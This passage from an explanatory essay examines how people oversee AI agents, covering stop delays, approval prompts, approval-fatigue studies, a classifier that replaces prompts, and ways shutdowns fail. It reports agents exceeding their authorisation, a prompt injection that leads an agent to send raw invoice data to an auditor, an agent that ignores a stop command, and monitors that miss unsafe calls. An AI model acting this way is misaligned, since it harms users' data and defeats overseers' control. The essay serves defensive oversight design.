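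Four of the paper's general loss scenarios explain the delay. The team may see the need to act but have a slow procedure, the warning may arrive late or be buried among routine data, or automated systems may have already picked up the harmful output when the stop arrives. None of these scenarios is about delivering the command. Another scenario, in which a different controller has to relay the stop, would cover delivery, but the paper links it only to cases where the team never gives the stop.

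The number of calls the agent makes in the meantime is:

calls before the stop = calls per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

Carlucci and colleagues include in the detection time a delay of about 30 minutes before a person reviews a case. The figure comes from OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, so it describes one company's practice. The 30 minutes begin only when an interaction is complete, and some agents work for hours on one task.

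Suppose a coding agent makes six calls a minute and goes straight on to its next task when it finishes one. All the numbers here except the 30 minutes are invented:

| Stage | Minutes | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| From the first harmful call to the end of the interaction | 20 | 120 |
| Until a person reviews the case | 30 | 180 |
| Until the team decides to stop the agent | 5 | 30 |
| Until the stop takes effect | 1 | 6 |
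| Total | 56 | 336 |

Even if the team decided instantly, the agent would still make 306 calls. A stop command can limit a long series of harmful calls, but it is nearly useless against a single destructive one, such as the call that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

Under the paper's constraint, overseers must be able to detect any action that matters for safety and intervene before the agent can complete it. If they can't, the system must slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the agent, audit everything it did in that period, repair the damage and change the design before restarting it.

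Slowing every call would make most agents too slow to be useful. To limit the agent in the example to ten calls in 56 minutes, the software would have to make it wait more than five minutes between calls. Holding back only the consequential calls causes less delay. The agent can then read files and edit a private copy at full speed while a deletion waits for review.

Reviewers' capacity also limits how many calls can be held for approval. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring sends roughly 30 summaries a week to human reviewers. If ten agents each held one call for approval every working day, those reviewers would have 50 more cases a week.

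### Whether people notice a harmful request

An approval comes before the call, so it avoids this delay, but it helps only if the person recognises the danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to read plans more critically than single commands.

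Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and swapped one approval prompt in each session for a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing approval prompts.

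Approvals work better when the person approving an action has better information about it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so a reviewer who sees only those could approve the request.

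Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
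| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display showed reviewers that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this display than with the log, but the advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

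In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. When a model handled the routine actions and referred the rest to people, they approved 46.1%.

A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions, and they approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. The groups aren't fully comparable because people in the third group saw only the actions that their own rules required them to review, and Yan later recruited extra participants for that group alone.

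Going beyond the task can be harmless. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action also let it permanently delete an old timesheet without having asked it to.

Harmful requests made up half of all requests in one of these experiments and seven of 18 in another, but Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session and missed it far more often. The tasks also differed, so this comparison can't prove that rarity caused the misses, but it fits what Hossain and colleagues expect, which is that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare, as they would be in most offices.

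Some users stop reading approval prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the reports, users had let actions run without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

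### Approving the exact call

An approval is unsafe if the agent can change the tool call afterwards. Hossain and colleagues therefore bind the approval to the tool, file and recipient that the reviewer saw, as recorded by a trusted program, and repeat the check if the arguments change.

Approving a call's exact arguments is not enough when they point to something that can change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code is in the script. The approval should therefore include a fingerprint of the script, as the release agent's approval does. The reviewer of the auditor's file also needs to know which data went into it. The constraint is that the software must not carry out an approved call if its arguments, or the contents of any file the call uses, have changed since the approval.

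### A classifier in place of the prompt

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Instead of asking the user about each risky call, the software asks a classifier, a language model that decides whether to permit it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

1. Rules permit calls that cannot change anything, and most edits to files within the project, without consulting the classifier.
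2. For other calls, a fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the call and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a wrong decision, or the tool results, which could contain planted instructions.

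In these tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Because there were only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated a loosely worded remark as consent. For example, "Clean up the PR" does not authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's history.

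The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, so adding human approval to the classifier would have made almost no difference in this test.

Records of actual use also favour the classifier, but less conclusively. Among sessions already flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and a model graded the harm. In a separate test, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate without it was only 0.09%, so the classifier could not have lowered it much.

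The classifier is also a controller, and its refusals can be unsafe. For example, it might block a rollback that the firm urgently needs. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user how to proceed, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface. Ending the process during a migration could leave records in mixed formats.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments because the mode's classifier may permit a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the system. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

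### When stopping fails or does damage

Yan recalls a safety researcher who told her agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The model receives a stop command sent by chat as just another message and may not act on it.

Carlucci and colleagues describe several ways in which a stop can fail or cause harm. The examples and the wording of the constraints are invented:

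| Problem | Office agent | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The stop needs the agent's cooperation. | The owner types "stop", and the agent continues deleting files. | A program outside the agent must be able to end its run. |
| A process started by the agent survives. | The owner ends the agent, but its price script keeps buying data. | The stop must cover every job that the agent has started. |
| A withdrawn permission still works. | The owner withdraws the agent's bank access, but an earlier login token remains valid. | Withdrawing access must also cancel existing tokens. |
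| The stop interrupts an operation. | The migration ends with 7,400 records converted and 4,600 unconverted. | The software must complete or undo the operation. |
| The stopped agent leaves a lock. | The bookkeeper cannot enter an invoice that is due. | The stop must release the agent's locks once the data is consistent. |

In the coding agent's table, a kill command is unsafe when the agent is working normally. But killing an agent that is doing harm can also leave data half-changed, so the context should include any operation still under way.

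Carlucci and colleagues require that the system never depend on the agent in a way that prevents a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown. If it does, the company must restore both options before the agent continues any work that matters for safety. If an ordinary shutdown fails, the company must cut the agent's network access, revoke its login details or end the process through the underlying infrastructure.

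These measures can conflict. Cutting network access stops a leak at once, but it can also interrupt a script that is moving records to another server. One "kill" command is therefore too coarse, for the same reason that one row for all shell commands is too coarse. A designer could provide three:

- "Hold" refuses new calls and lets the current one finish.
- "Finish safely" completes or undoes the current operation and then ends the agent and its jobs.
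- "End now" cuts off access and ends everything immediately.

The owner would choose "finish safely" for a migration that slows the server and "end now" for a script that is sending out client files. If one script does both, neither choice is safe. Running the migration in a database transaction removes the conflict.

### Fewer approvals, and what they cannot protect

People have limited time for approvals, so fewer prompts would let them spend more time on each one. In Yan's study, participants who decided on all 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. Reviewers with the consequence display took a median of 33 seconds per decision, a pace that would allow about four decisions in 142 seconds.

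The few approval requests that people receive should concern actions that are hard to undo or that depend on facts only a person knows. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that these requests should show whether an action can be reversed, so that users don't treat all actions of one type as equally risky. A program can handle many of the remaining cases. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block tool calls without asking anyone, the number of runs in which one small model carried out an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. They propose sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence.

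Approvals do not reliably stop unsafe actions. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and Alexey Grigorev saw his agent's destructive plan and let it continue. A wrongful deletion therefore stays in the table of unsafe calls even if it requires approval, as it would with any other safeguard.

Removing people altogether would lose information that only they have, such as the owner's knowledge of the lawsuit. The firm can require his approval to delete the contract and still have other protections. If the tool keeps deleted files for 30 days, he has time to correct a mistaken approval. But he can't undo the disclosure of a client's tax return once a stranger has read it, so the firm would do better to deny the agent access to tax returns than to rely on him to notice one in an attachment.
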